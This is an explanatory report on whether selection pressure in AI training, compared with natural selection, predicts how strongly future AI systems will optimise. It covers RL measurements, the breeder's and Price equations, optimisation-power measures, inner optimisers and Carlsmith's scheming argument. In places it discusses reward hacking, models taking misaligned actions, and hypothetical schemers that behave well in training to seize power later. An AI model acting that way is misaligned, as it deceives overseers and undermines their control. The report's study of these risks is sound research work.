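# What the selection pressure seen in AI training can tell us about the strength of optimisation in advanced AI

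## The inference and the ideas it rests on

Selection pressure is how strongly a process favours some variants over others. The term comes from biology, where the process is natural selection and the variants are organisms. Writers on AI also apply it to training, which favours some of a system's behaviours over others. Many arguments about advanced AI start from the strength of this pressure, in today's training or in evolution, and conclude that training will shape future systems very strongly, that those systems will be very good at achieving their aims, or that they will have some aims rather than others.

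*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) measured how much reinforcement learning (RL) changed Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. RL is training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. The team took answers that two RL-trained versions of the model had written to AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. At every token (a word or piece of a word), it compared the odds that the model gave to each possible next token before and after RL. More than 98% of positions showed almost no difference under a tightly constrained training method called SimpleRL, and more than 83% under a looser one called DAPO. Yet accuracy rose from about 8% to about 25% with SimpleRL and to about 44% with DAPO. The team then let the original model write the answers and swapped in tokens from the SimpleRL version only where the two disagreed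 sharply. An average of 38 swaps per answer, under 4% of the text, was enough to reach 25%.

It is hard to say whether that change is small or large, and counting how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) changed doesn't settle it either. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that later training altered roughly 98% of the parameters in every variant of another Alibaba model, Qwen3-14B, whereas *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes RL updates as sparse, changing fewer parameters than training on example answers does. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the models differ and the threshold below which a change counts as zero may differ too.

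Suppose the developer plans a far more capable successor with far more RL. The Qwen figures could be used to support two opposite predictions, both of which go well beyond what was measured. One is that the successor will remain mostly what its earlier training made it, because RL changed the model only slightly. The other is that heavier RL might do almost anything, because a few dozen altered choices were enough to triple a score.

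Developers reason this way about their own systems. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from February 2026, states that the company scaled up RL by a large factor and saw no significant rise in reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing the task as intended. The exception was work through a graphical computer interface, where the model was moderately more over-eager. Anthropic also thinks Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of its own, partly because its predecessor, which had similar training and abilities, showed no warning signs in wide use. This argument requires a similar predecessor that is not dramatically less capable, so Anthropic says it cannot be relied on for every future model. Anthropic reached the same judgement about the goals of the later Claude Mythos Preview, but by then it had seen a willingness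 to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks.

### Training a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and gives out a probability for each possible next token, and its parameters (or weights) determine which probabilities it gives. To train it, engineers define a cost J that is high when the outputs are bad, and then use gradient descent to bring the cost down. Each step changes every parameter θᵢ according to the rule

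θᵢ → θᵢ − ε · ∂J/∂θᵢ

where ∂J/∂θᵢ is how fast the cost rises as that parameter rises, and ε, the learning rate, is a small number. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this to finding the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. If ε is small enough, the cost falls by about ε times the squared length of the gradient, so each step goes downhill. But the rule uses only the slope underfoot. It can come to rest in a local dip with a much deeper valley over the next ridge.

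In practice engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. This takes much less computation, and the noise can help. Hanada imagines a classifier of cats and dogs whose training pictures include several huskies in snow. The full set of pictures may produce a dip that corresponds to the false rule "snow means dog", but that dip vanishes whenever a batch includes none of the huskies.

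Large language models are first pretrained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Developers don't ultimately want a text predictor, as Anthropic explains on its Alignment Science Blog, but accurate prediction requires many other skills. For instance, being able to multiply helps a model continue a worked solution of 347 × 28. Pretraining produces a base model, which is the model before RL or other later training. A base model can be awkward to use because it may continue a question with more questions.

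RL starts from there. The model makes an attempt at a task, called an episode, and a score usually arrives at the end. The score may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, or from a reward model, a second network that engineers have trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. The simplest version of the method then pushes up the logarithm of the probability of each response the model has generated, in proportion to the reward R that the response earned:

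gradient of expected reward = average of R · ∂(log π)/∂θ

where π is the probability that the model gives to its own response. As Hanada points out, this is the pretraining gradient with two alterations. The text now comes from the model, and the reward weights it.

So a response the model never generates gets no direct reinforcement. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) picked out 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right after it. When they sampled the pre-RL model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, so RL had made rare successes common. But when they trained a related model for another 2,000 steps, its accuracy, ignoring formatting, rose from 30% to 41%, which they consider a modest but real gain in reasoning. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*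 (2026) describes the continuing dispute over whether RL teaches new strategies or changes how often the model uses ones it already has.

Engineers usually limit how far RL can change a model. One common method, PPO, removes any gain from changing a response's probability by more than about 20% in one round. Engineers can also penalise the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those it had before RL. They do this because the reward is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. A model optimised too far for a reward model's score can write nonsense that scores very well.

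### What natural selection needs

Natural selection requires variation, heredity, and differences in reproduction that depend on the variation. Suppose birds hunt a population of pale and dark beetles on dark soil and catch the pale ones more easily. If the beetles inherit their colour, the next generation will be darker. If all the beetles were pale, the birds could not make the next generation darker. If the colour came from dust and not from parents, the survivors would be darker but their offspring would be no different. If the birds caught both kinds equally, the proportions would change only by chance, which biologists call genetic drift.

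The beetles also show the difference between selection pressure and the response to selection. The pressure is how much worse pale beetles fare than dark ones, and the response is how much darker the next generation is. With the dusty beetles, strong pressure produces no response.

Gradient training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, with no births or deaths, so anyone who speaks of selection here has to say what the variants are. In RL, they could be the different responses a model gives to the same task. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, instead treats "cognitive patterns" as the variants. These are computations inside the model that influence its behaviour, such as one that triggers grabbing when trash is in view. If grabbing trash earns reward, RL gives that pattern more influence over behaviour, and in this sense selects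 it. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that this account leaves out many of the concrete ways motivations could arise.

### Three different conclusions

People who use selection pressure in training to draw conclusions about advanced AI may be arguing for any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

They may mean that training will shape future systems more strongly, or less strongly, than it shapes present ones. This is a claim about the outer process, which shapes a system from outside, as gradient training and natural selection do. How strongly training shapes a system depends on how much training developers do, how informative their rewards are and how readily the models change. We can infer little from this about what the finished system is like. A developer could use an enormous amount of computation to train a network to read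 handwritten postcodes, and it would read them extremely well without pursuing any goal.

They may mean that the finished system will be a powerful optimiser. Optimisation power measures how unlikely chance would be to produce an outcome at least as good, by some stated ranking, and researchers often express it in bits. This power need not come from training. For example, a chess program can find strong moves using a search procedure that programmers wrote by hand.

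Or they may mean that the system will have a particular aim, such as getting reward, doing what its developers intended, or pursuing some goal that nobody chose. We can't infer the aim from the strength of the pressure, because different aims can produce the same rewarded behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. An agent that wants reward would try to maximise that sum. So could an agent that wants some distant outcome and expects to have more influence over it if it does well in training, or one with a patchwork of narrower motives that together happen to produce the highest score. In the essay's simplified model, selection favours all three equally, but they could behave very differently once training is over. Selection may even favour the motives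 the developers intended less than these, if disobeying instructions is sometimes rewarded.

### The outer process and the inner optimiser

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction the field usually uses, between what a system's makers optimise it *for* and what the system itself optimises for, if anything. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on how it works, not on its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

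Training by gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through possible weights. The paper calls it the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word it translates as "below". "Inner optimiser" is a plainer term that also covers systems that reach goals by learning. It refers to the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not to a smaller agent inside it. Hanada stresses that this is not specific to RL, and that next-word prediction could also produce an inner optimiser.

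The inner optimiser's objective need not match the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, since both earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might then skilfully go to the wrong place. Their other illustration is human evolution, which they offer only as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof.

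Why would training produce a searcher at all? For many tasks it has no need to. Simple rules suffice for perfect tic-tac-toe. The paper's main argument is that search becomes worthwhile as situations become more diverse, and it has a toy model to make the point. Let training have P units of optimisation power to spend, and let there be N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. A model that can do x units of search whenever it runs costs f(x) units to produce. The remainder goes into tuning ready-made responses, and training has to spread it over all N situations. Search at run time goes entirely into the situation at hand. Each situation therefore gets

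(P − f(x))/N + x

and the authors assume that training settles on the x that makes this largest. Calculus then gives a simple rule: search keeps paying until one more unit of it would cost N units of training. With some invented numbers, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 5x². If there are 10 situations, the best x is 1, and nearly all of the 100.5 units each situation gets come from tuning. If there are 100, the best x is 10, and search supplies 10 units out of 15.

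Another argument is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be much shorter to encode than all the answers it would find. A method for solving any maze takes fewer instructions than the turn-by-turn route through one long maze, so strong enough pressure towards brevity might produce a general maze-solver from a single maze. Predicting people, who plan, might also require machinery for planning that a model could then reuse, which would matter for any model trained on human writing.

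They give considerations on the other side as well. Gradient descent takes small steps that each have to help, more or less, and half a search algorithm may be no use, so training may never reach the whole one. A penalty on running time favours stored rules of thumb over search. So does an arrangement in which developers spend vastly more computation on training a model than on running it, which was the case for many systems in 2019. (Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have since moved a good deal of computation to run time.)

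The authors presented all this as a hypothesis. They said that their toy model made questionable assumptions, that the conditions under which training finds inner optimisers were very poorly understood, and that they expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then. They deliberately offered theory rather than examples. They also warned that, without a general and precise definition of an optimiser, it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one.

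### The chain from pressure to power

To get from an observation about today's training to a claim about the power of a future system, an argument needs four links:

1. Measured pressure: how strongly the present process favours some behaviour over other behaviour.
2. Response: how much change that pressure produces in the model, given what the model could already do and how easily training can alter it.
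3. Behaviour under greater pressure: what becomes of the relation between pressure and response when developers apply ten or a thousand times as much.
4. Power of the product: how strong an optimiser the changed system is.

The Qwen comparison measures a response to training pressure. Anthropic's remark about reward hacking compares responses at two levels of RL, so it is evidence about the effect of greater pressure. The 2019 paper addresses how powerful the trained system will be when it discusses the conditions under which training yields an inner optimiser, but much of it is about what such an optimiser would aim at and how to align it. The claim that training will strongly shape future systems needs only the first three links, while the claim that those systems will be strong optimisers also needs the fourth. A conclusion about what a system will aim at needs a further premise about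 which of the aims that fit the training record the system actually acquires. An argument that starts from evolution must first show that what holds for natural selection also holds for gradient descent.

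## How selection pressure is measured and how it turns into change

### Measures from biology

Breeders measure selection pressure with the selection differential, S. This is the average of a trait among the individuals that reproduce, minus its average in the whole population. Suppose a field of maize averages 200 cm in height and a breeder takes seed only from taller plants, which average 210 cm. Then S is 10 cm. The response, R, is how much taller the next generation is, and the breeder's equation connects the two:

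R = h²S

Here h² is the heritability of the trait, roughly the share of its variation that parents pass on to their offspring. If h² is 0.3, R is 3 cm and the next generation averages 203 cm. If h² is 0, perhaps because the plants are genetically identical and the taller ones grew in better soil, the next generation averages 200 cm again, even though the breeder selected just as strongly.

The Price equation covers more cases. Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, writes it as

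Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

θ is the value of the trait in each individual and Δθ̄ is the change in its average. w is relative fitness, which is how many offspring an individual leaves compared with the average, so w itself averages 1. The first term is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It gives the change that comes from some types becoming more common, and it is the same quantity as S. The second term is the average difference between offspring and parent, with successful parents counting for more.

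The pale and dark beetles from earlier show how the two terms combine. Suppose half the population is pale, scored 0, and half is dark, scored 1, and that because of the birds, dark beetles have three times as many offspring as pale ones. Then w is 1.5 for dark beetles and 0.5 for pale ones, and the first term is 0.25. If offspring have their parents' colour, the second term is zero and average darkness rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the colour is only dust, the offspring of both kinds average 0.5, so the second term is −0.25, which cancels the first, and average darkness stays at 0.5. In the maize example with h² at 0.3, the first term is 10 and the second is −7.

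Frank stresses that the equation is notation. It follows from the definition of an average and assumes nothing about how the values change, so it can't predict anything without further facts. It is useful because it makes people account for both terms, whereas someone who argues that training "selects for" a behaviour is usually thinking only of the first.

The first term can itself be broken in two. Frank writes it as M·f, where f is the slope of fitness against the trait and M is how much the trait varies. If M is close to zero, even very severe selection hardly moves the average. With several traits, M also records how they vary together, and then selection on one trait can shift another. If tall maize plants tend to have large ears, a breeder who looks only at height will get larger ears too. (Frank goes on to derive the steps of gradient descent from the same equation.)

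In RL, if every response a model gives to a problem fails, reward doesn't covary with any feature of the responses, so training has nothing to favour, however much the developer wants the problem solved. The second term is harder to translate. A gradient step that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others, because they all depend on the same weights. Developers have no established heritability figure for this process.

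### Measures used for AI

People who write about AI more often measure how good an outcome is, or how far a model has moved. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of the first kind in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks all possible outcomes by some preference, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction. The result is in bits, and each extra bit halves the chance that an outcome picked at random would be at least as good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of the second best of eight outcomes, which is worth 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good.

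The number of bits depends on what counts as chance. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a correct answer is worth about 10 bits against random guessing, but only 3 against a model that already gets the problem right one time in eight. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people take their own intelligence as the baseline, so they see little merit in a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He also concedes that nobody will be able to calculate exact figures for most real problems.

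Commenters on the essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. A process that finds a one-in-a-million outcome by trying a million things gets the same 20 bits as one that finds it at the first attempt. Another commenter later proposed separating power, which an observer can judge from results alone, from effort or "pressure", which depends on how the search works and what resources it uses. The distinction is helpful here because bits of optimisation power describe the result of training and don't measure how much pressure training applied to get it.

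For KL divergence, which measures movement away from the base model, let q(y) be the probability that the base model gives to a response y, and p(y) the probability after training. Then

KL = sum over all y of p(y) · ln(p(y)/q(y))

The ratio p(y)/q(y) is how many times likelier training has made output y. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the trained model's outputs. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Researchers sometimes use KL divergence as a measure of optimisation pressure, but this report treats it as a measure of the response to that pressure, because it describes how much training changed the outputs.

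The two measures are easiest to compare in best-of-n sampling, where a developer draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Imagine all the responses the model might give, laid out from worst (position 0) to best (position 1). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single draw to land near position u. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

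KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, which is 1.84 nats or 2.65 bits. But the winner is the best of 16, and a one-in-sixteen outcome is worth 4 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. (Measured against everything the base model might say, it's slightly more, since a fresh draw would beat the winner one time in 17.)

The figures differ because the best of 16 responses isn't always in the top sixteenth of what the model can produce. The chance that none of the 16 reaches the top sixteenth is (15/16)¹⁶, or about 36%. If a developer could always draw from the top sixteenth, the distribution would move by exactly 4 bits of KL, and the two measures would agree.

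Keeping the worst response instead of the best also shows what each measure counts. The table adds the breeder's S, in standard deviations of the score, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Measure | Best of 16 | Worst of 16 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | 4 bits | 0 bits | How rare so good a result is |
| KL from the base model | 1.84 nats | 1.84 nats | How far the outputs have moved, in any direction |
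| Selection differential | +1.77 | −1.77 | How much better the selected response scores |

Unlike the other two rows, the last row shows that improvement depends on how much the responses vary in quality. If the model's 16 responses are nearly equal, a standard deviation is a tiny amount of score, and 4 bits of ranking produce almost no improvement. The KL formula assumes that no two responses tie. Suppose the score is simply right or wrong and the model is right half the time. The best of 16 will then almost always be right, and the KL is about 0.69 nats. With 1,000 responses, the KL would still be about 0.69 nats, but the formula would give 5.9.

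Best-of-n is also selection without inheritance. The model's weights don't change, so the next 16 draws come from the same distribution as before, much like the offspring of the dusty beetles. The selection has a lasting effect only if the developer then trains the model on the winners. We can't tell from a report of "1.84 nats of optimisation" whether the developer did so.

### When an advantage is too small

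A beneficial gene variant can still disappear, because in a finite population some of its carriers will die or fail to breed by bad luck. The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the probability that a variant eventually spreads to everyone, which biologists call fixation. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives his formula in a general form. For a single new copy of a gene in a species like ours, with two copies per individual, it becomes

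P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

s is the selection coefficient, the proportional advantage in fitness that one copy confers. N is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. It is often far below a head count. *Evidence for Widespread Degradation of Gene Control Regions in Hominid Genomes* cites estimates of 10,000 to 30,000 for humans and chimpanzees.

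When N is 10,000, a variant with no effect has a 1 in 20,000 chance of fixation, or 0.00005. With an advantage of s = 0.001, the chance is about 0.002, which is 40 times the neutral chance, although the variant is still lost 499 times out of 500. With s = 0.000001, the chance is about 0.000051, only 2% higher than neutral, so the outcome is effectively a matter of luck.

The dividing line between chance and selection is roughly where N times s equals 1, so the same variant can be above it in one species and below it in another. The paper on hominid genomes puts the effective population of house mice at 450,000 to 810,000. A mutation that lowers fitness by one part in 100,000 would have an Ns of about 0.1 to 0.3 in humans, where it could spread by chance, and about 5 to 8 in mice, where selection would usually remove it. The paper suggests that weak selection in humans may explain why the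 DNA that controls our genes seems to have changed so freely.

The threshold also limits how finely selection can tune a trait. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* describes this as the drift-barrier hypothesis. As a population's rate of harmful mutations falls, each further reduction gives a smaller advantage. Eventually a variant that lowers the rate is no more likely to become fixed than a neutral one, and improvement stops before the rate reaches its best possible value.

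Gradient training has a similar source of noise, because SGD estimates the slope from a small batch of examples. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measured how much this matters with the gradient noise scale:

noise scale = tr(Σ)/|G|²

G is the true gradient, averaged over all the data. Σ describes how the gradients from single examples scatter around G, and tr(Σ) adds up that scatter over all the parameters. The noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², is the batch size at which the expected squared error in the estimated gradient equals the squared length of the true gradient. In their theory, a step with a batch of size B makes 1/(1 + noise scale/B) of the progress that a step using the true gradient would make. If the noise scale is 10,000, a batch of 100 makes about 1% of that progress, a batch of 10,000 makes half, and a batch of a million makes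 99%.

This simple version assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. "An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" calls that assumption unrealistic, but finds that the simple version usually differs from a fuller one only by a small constant factor. In tests on eight tasks, from recognising digits to playing the video game Dota 2, it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. The noise scale also rose during training as the loss fell. Presumably the gradient shrinks as the easy improvements run out and the rest become harder to tell from noise, which looks much like the drift barrier.

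But a training run can repeat the measurement. As McCandlish and colleagues explain, the noise in many successive steps averages out, so together they still move the model in the right direction. For a rough calculation, suppose that a change to the model gives a small advantage, with average slope g, and that single examples scatter around this average with standard deviation σ. After E examples, the consistent push adds up to about E·g and the noise to about σ·√E, so the push is larger once E exceeds (σ/g)². That takes a million examples if g is a thousandth of σ, and a trillion if g is a millionth of σ.

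This generously assumes that the slope stays the same while everything else in the model changes, but it does show how training differs from evolution in a population. A gene variant eliminated by drift is gone unless it arises again. In training, a slope outweighed by noise at one step is usually still there at the next, so a longer run can act on smaller advantages.

### Will training remove wasted computation?

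Some arguments about AI only work if selection responds to very small differences between models. *Scheming AIs* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) discusses one such argument while asking whether a model might behave well in training only as a way of getting power later. Unlike an honest model, such a schemer has to work out that performing well serves its longer plan and keep checking whether the time has come to act. If this extra reasoning uses computation that could have gone into the task, training may favour models that don't do it.

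Carlsmith estimates how much extra reasoning a schemer has to do. He imagines a network that can do at most 10,000 steps of computation in sequence on each input, and supposes that deciding to play along takes at least ten of them, or about 0.1% of the available computation. On the other hand, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so its goal might be simpler. Carlsmith estimates that this would save at most about a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001%. He concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning seems larger than the advantage of the simpler goal.

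He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", and notes that it may not apply to a model that can do the extra reasoning in parallel or remember its conclusion from earlier. Even if the two pressures can be compared, knowing which is larger isn't enough to make a prediction, because both could be too small to matter. A gene variant with s = 0.000001 has a thousand times the advantage of one with s = 0.000000001, but in a population of 10,000, chance would determine whether either one spread.

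The effect of waste on training depends on how much it lowers reward, and wasting 0.1% of the computation could lower reward noticeably or not at all. Suppose a model passes a task half the time, so that the standard deviation of a single result is 0.5. If the wasted steps lower its success rate by 0.1 percentage points, then by the rule above it should take about 250,000 episodes to distinguish the difference from noise. If they lower it by 0.001 points, it should take about 2.5 billion. And if the model finishes its useful work with a thousand steps to spare, the ten wasted steps don't lower reward, so there is no slope to detect, however many episodes are averaged.

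Carlsmith allows for this with the idea of slack, which is how far a model can fall short of the best possible reward before training changes it. The disadvantage of scheming matters more when slack is low. He also mentions that training might favour faster computation regardless of its effect on reward, which would put scheming at a disadvantage even on easy tasks. Developers could also deliberately increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure or limiting their computation.

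So training won't necessarily remove every slightly wasteful computation. Given enough episodes, it may well remove waste that measurably reduces reward, if a series of small changes can do so without damaging something useful along the way. Whether scheming would be waste of that kind depends on the task and the training run, and can't be determined from the percentage of computation it uses.

### Fitness is a measure

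A well-known argument about AI starts from the claim that evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an individual's own reproduction and its help to relatives who share its genes. Humans don't pursue fitness, as their use of contraception shows, so an AI that developers optimise for some goal may not pursue that goal either. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala thinks the opening claim misdescribes what evolution does.

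Sotala imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 are light, 48 are intermediate and 16 are dark, and a single gene with a light and a dark variant accounts for most of the difference. The breeder lets all the light moths reproduce, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each moth that reproduces passes on 100 gene copies, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark variant goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. These fitness values measure how strongly the breeder favoured lightness. It would be odd to say the breeder was optimising for fitness, because whatever the breeder favoured would by definition have had the highest fitness.

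Sotala thinks the same is true when birds do the selecting. What birds select for also keeps changing. Soot from factories made dark moths harder to see in English cities, and cleaner air later reversed the advantage. On this view, humans evolved to want many particular things, including sex and children, and mostly still want them. An AI whose developers always rewarded the same thing might keep it as a goal even more reliably, though Sotala is wary of relying on the analogy.

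The best reply, from a commenter on the post, is that selection by a breeder and selection by birds have different causes. A breeder could choose a colour at random and then arrange for moths of that colour to reproduce. In nature, the surroundings determine which colour helps moths survive and reproduce, and that colour becomes common. Survival and reproduction therefore describe what natural selection favours better than any one colour does. Another commenter, in the LessWrong discussion of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, adds that selection favours every rule that produces the same behaviour in the conditions so far. Animals that move between cold and warm places are selected for fitness, and equally for "long fur if cold, short fur if warm". Which of these rules a creature ends up with depends on how complex each is to build, and the commenter expects the same of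 an AI trained on human values.

Sotala accepted part of this. He agreed that a drive can persist while its consequences change, so training an AI to do X in one setting gives no particular assurance that it will do X in a very different one. He rejected a stronger claim, which he saw in some versions of the argument, that evolution gives us good reason to expect the AI's behaviour to become unrecognisably different from X. His critic replied that the worry had only ever depended on the weaker claim.

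### Selection without a mechanism

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks many people use selection arguments to avoid understanding how training works. They reason that training selects for reward, so a sufficiently trained model will care about reward. They say little about how strong the selection is, how large the network is, how long training lasts or what changes training can make.

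He illustrates this with a gunsmith who knows the basics of natural selection but little about animals. Wolves with sniper rifles would have an enormous advantage over other wolves, so the gunsmith concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles. But no series of mutations leads to a sniper rifle. In Frank's equation, the slope f is huge but the variation M is zero.

Turner also gives an example from RL. Suppose a game-playing system could earn a million points by performing 300 precise actions that trigger a glitch. The system will almost certainly never stumble on the sequence, so training will never reinforce it. He points out that selection for human approval is exactly as strong as selection for "human approval until next year, and then something else", since the two have earned identical rewards so far. Turner would agree that it is reasonable to think the second less likely because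 it is more complicated, but that is already an argument about mechanism.

We can often predict the results of selection without knowing much about the mechanism. Breeders improved crops and livestock long before anyone knew what a gene was, and the breeder's equation needs only a heritability, which they can estimate by comparing parents with offspring. RL offers some support too. A system trained to score well at an Atari game usually still scores well when the game starts from a different position, as Turner's opponent observed in one exchange. Turner grants that if we can see a trait vary among the candidates, we know that some mechanism produces the variation, even if we can't say what it is.

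That reply works best for traits that show up during selection. A breeder can measure the height of maize, but nobody can measure during training how a model would behave in situations that training never includes, and SGD has no access to that behaviour either. The same exchange compares this to hiring a dogsitter. Rejecting anyone who steals during the interview helps a little, because someone who steals in front of the interviewer will probably also steal when the owner is out. How much it helps depends on how strongly the two kinds of theft are correlated, which the interviewer can't learn from the interview.

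## What the mathematics shares between gradient training and natural selection

Turner complains that selection arguments skip the mechanism. One could answer him by showing that natural selection and gradient descent are fundamentally the same mechanism, so that what biologists know about natural selection also applies to gradient descent. Several people have tried to prove something like this, and their results are sound but weaker than the word "equivalent" suggests.

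### From mutation to gradient

Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, begins with a simple model of evolution. An organism's genome is a list of numbers, x, and a function f(x) scores how well suited the organism is to its surroundings. The organism splits into an exact copy of itself and a mutant, x + m, where m is a small random change. The two compete, and the winner becomes the next parent. The higher the mutant's score relative to the copy's, the more likely the mutant is to win. If the copy wins, the genome stays the same and the organism splits again. A "step" is the first mutation that wins.

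The proof has three stages:

1. The chance that a particular mutation m becomes the step is proportional to the chance that it arises times the chance that it wins.
2. Because m is tiny, the difference in score is almost exactly |∇f| · |m| · cos θ. Here ∇f is the gradient, which points in the direction where f rises fastest and is as long as the slope is steep, and θ is the angle between the mutation and the gradient. Among mutations of the same size, the chance of winning therefore depends only on how closely they point uphill.
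3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction. For every mutation that veers to one side of the gradient, there is an equally likely mirror image that veers to the other side and has the same chance of winning, so the sideways movements average to zero. Uphill and downhill movements don't cancel, because uphill mutations win more often.

So the average step points exactly along the gradient. Training lowers a loss and this process raises a score, which is only a difference in sign.

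Suppose the genome has two numbers, and the score rises by 2 for each unit of the first and by 1 for each unit of the second. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only four mutations are possible, all equally likely, and that the mutant wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in score.

| Mutation | Difference in score | Chance of winning | Chance of being the step |
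|---|---|---|---|
| First number +0.1 | +0.2 | 0.550 | 27.5% |
| First number −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.450 | 22.5% |
| Second number +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.525 | 26.25% |
| Second number −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.475 | 23.75% |

On average, the first number rises by 0.1 × (0.275 − 0.225), which is 0.005, and the second by 0.0025. The ratio of these increases is 2 to 1, the same as the ratio of the slopes. Gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.0025 would make the same step.

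That is only the average. Each actual step is 0.1 long, and about 46% of them go downhill. After 100 steps, the first number has risen by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so many lineages will have ended up lower than they started. After 10,000 steps on the same slope, it has risen by about 50, with a standard deviation of about 7.

Sourbut lists six simplifying assumptions, and says that none of them is wholly true of real natural selection:

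1. The fitness function never changes.
2. The genome is continuous and always has the same number of dimensions.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are infinitesimally small.
5. The population never exceeds two.
6. Organisms don't mix their genes, through sex or otherwise.

Without the third assumption, the average step can point away from the gradient. In the example, if the second number mutated twice as often as the first, both would rise by the same amount on average, even though the slope is twice as steep for the first. Without the fourth assumption, the process responds to the difference in score over a whole jump rather than to the slope at the starting point.

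Sourbut can relax the fifth assumption if mutations are so rare that each one either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next arises. The chance of winning then becomes the chance of fixation. He can also drop the fifth and sixth assumptions together and allow many mutations to spread at once through a population that mixes its genes. That requires a seventh assumption, that the whole population eventually mixes, so it never splits into separate species. It also depends more heavily on mutations being infinitesimal, since one mutation must not affect the advantage of another. Sourbut gives only a sketch of this last version, which is the closest of the three to real evolution.

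### The dispute over "equivalent"

Sourbut concluded that natural selection in this form "really is nothing but" an implementation of stochastic gradient descent. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that a mathematical equivalence should make two things exactly the same under the stated conditions, and that these two differ in step size and noise.

In plain gradient descent, a slope ten times as steep gives a step ten times as long. Sourbut's proof requires only that a bigger advantage never lowers the chance of winning, so the step need not be proportional to the slope. For a genome of one number, with the same mutations of 0.1 up or down and the same rule for winning, the average step is 0.01 on a slope of 2, 0.076 on a slope of 20 and 0.1 on a slope of 200. It can never exceed 0.1, because no mutation is longer. Gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.005 would move 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on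 the same slopes. If the fitter offspring always won, which the proof also allows, the step would be 0.1 on any upward slope.

The noise in SGD differs from the noise in Sourbut's model because it comes from the examples in each batch. Suppose every training example pushes two weights up together or down together, and these pushes cancel over the whole dataset. Any single batch will still move both weights, and always in the same direction as each other. In Sourbut's model, the slope for both weights is zero, so selection doesn't act on them and they drift independently.

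Nostalgebraist also thought it unremarkable that the gradient appears in the result. Everything in the model is symmetrical except f, and when mutations are tiny only the slope of f matters, so the average step can only point along the gradient. If that were enough to make a process gradient descent, nearly every optimiser that works from nearby points would count.

Sourbut replied that a simplified model can still be useful, and that engineers rarely use plain SGD. Adam, which they often use instead, also changes the size of steps and is usually much faster. He doubted that such differences affect the conclusions people want to draw from the analogy. He suggested that a version with varying environments could produce correlated noise too, but acknowledged that he had not shown the noise was equivalent. He later described his models as equivalent to something in the broad class of stochastic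 gradient methods, and granted that "SGD" without qualification might mislead.

Nostalgebraist is right about the word, and also right that whether the differences between gradient training and natural selection matter depends on the conclusion being drawn. They can be ignored when arguing that neither process plans ahead, but not when predicting which network training will produce. Even SGD and Adam, which resemble each other far more than either resembles evolution, arrive at solutions with different characteristics.

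### Mutating a neural network

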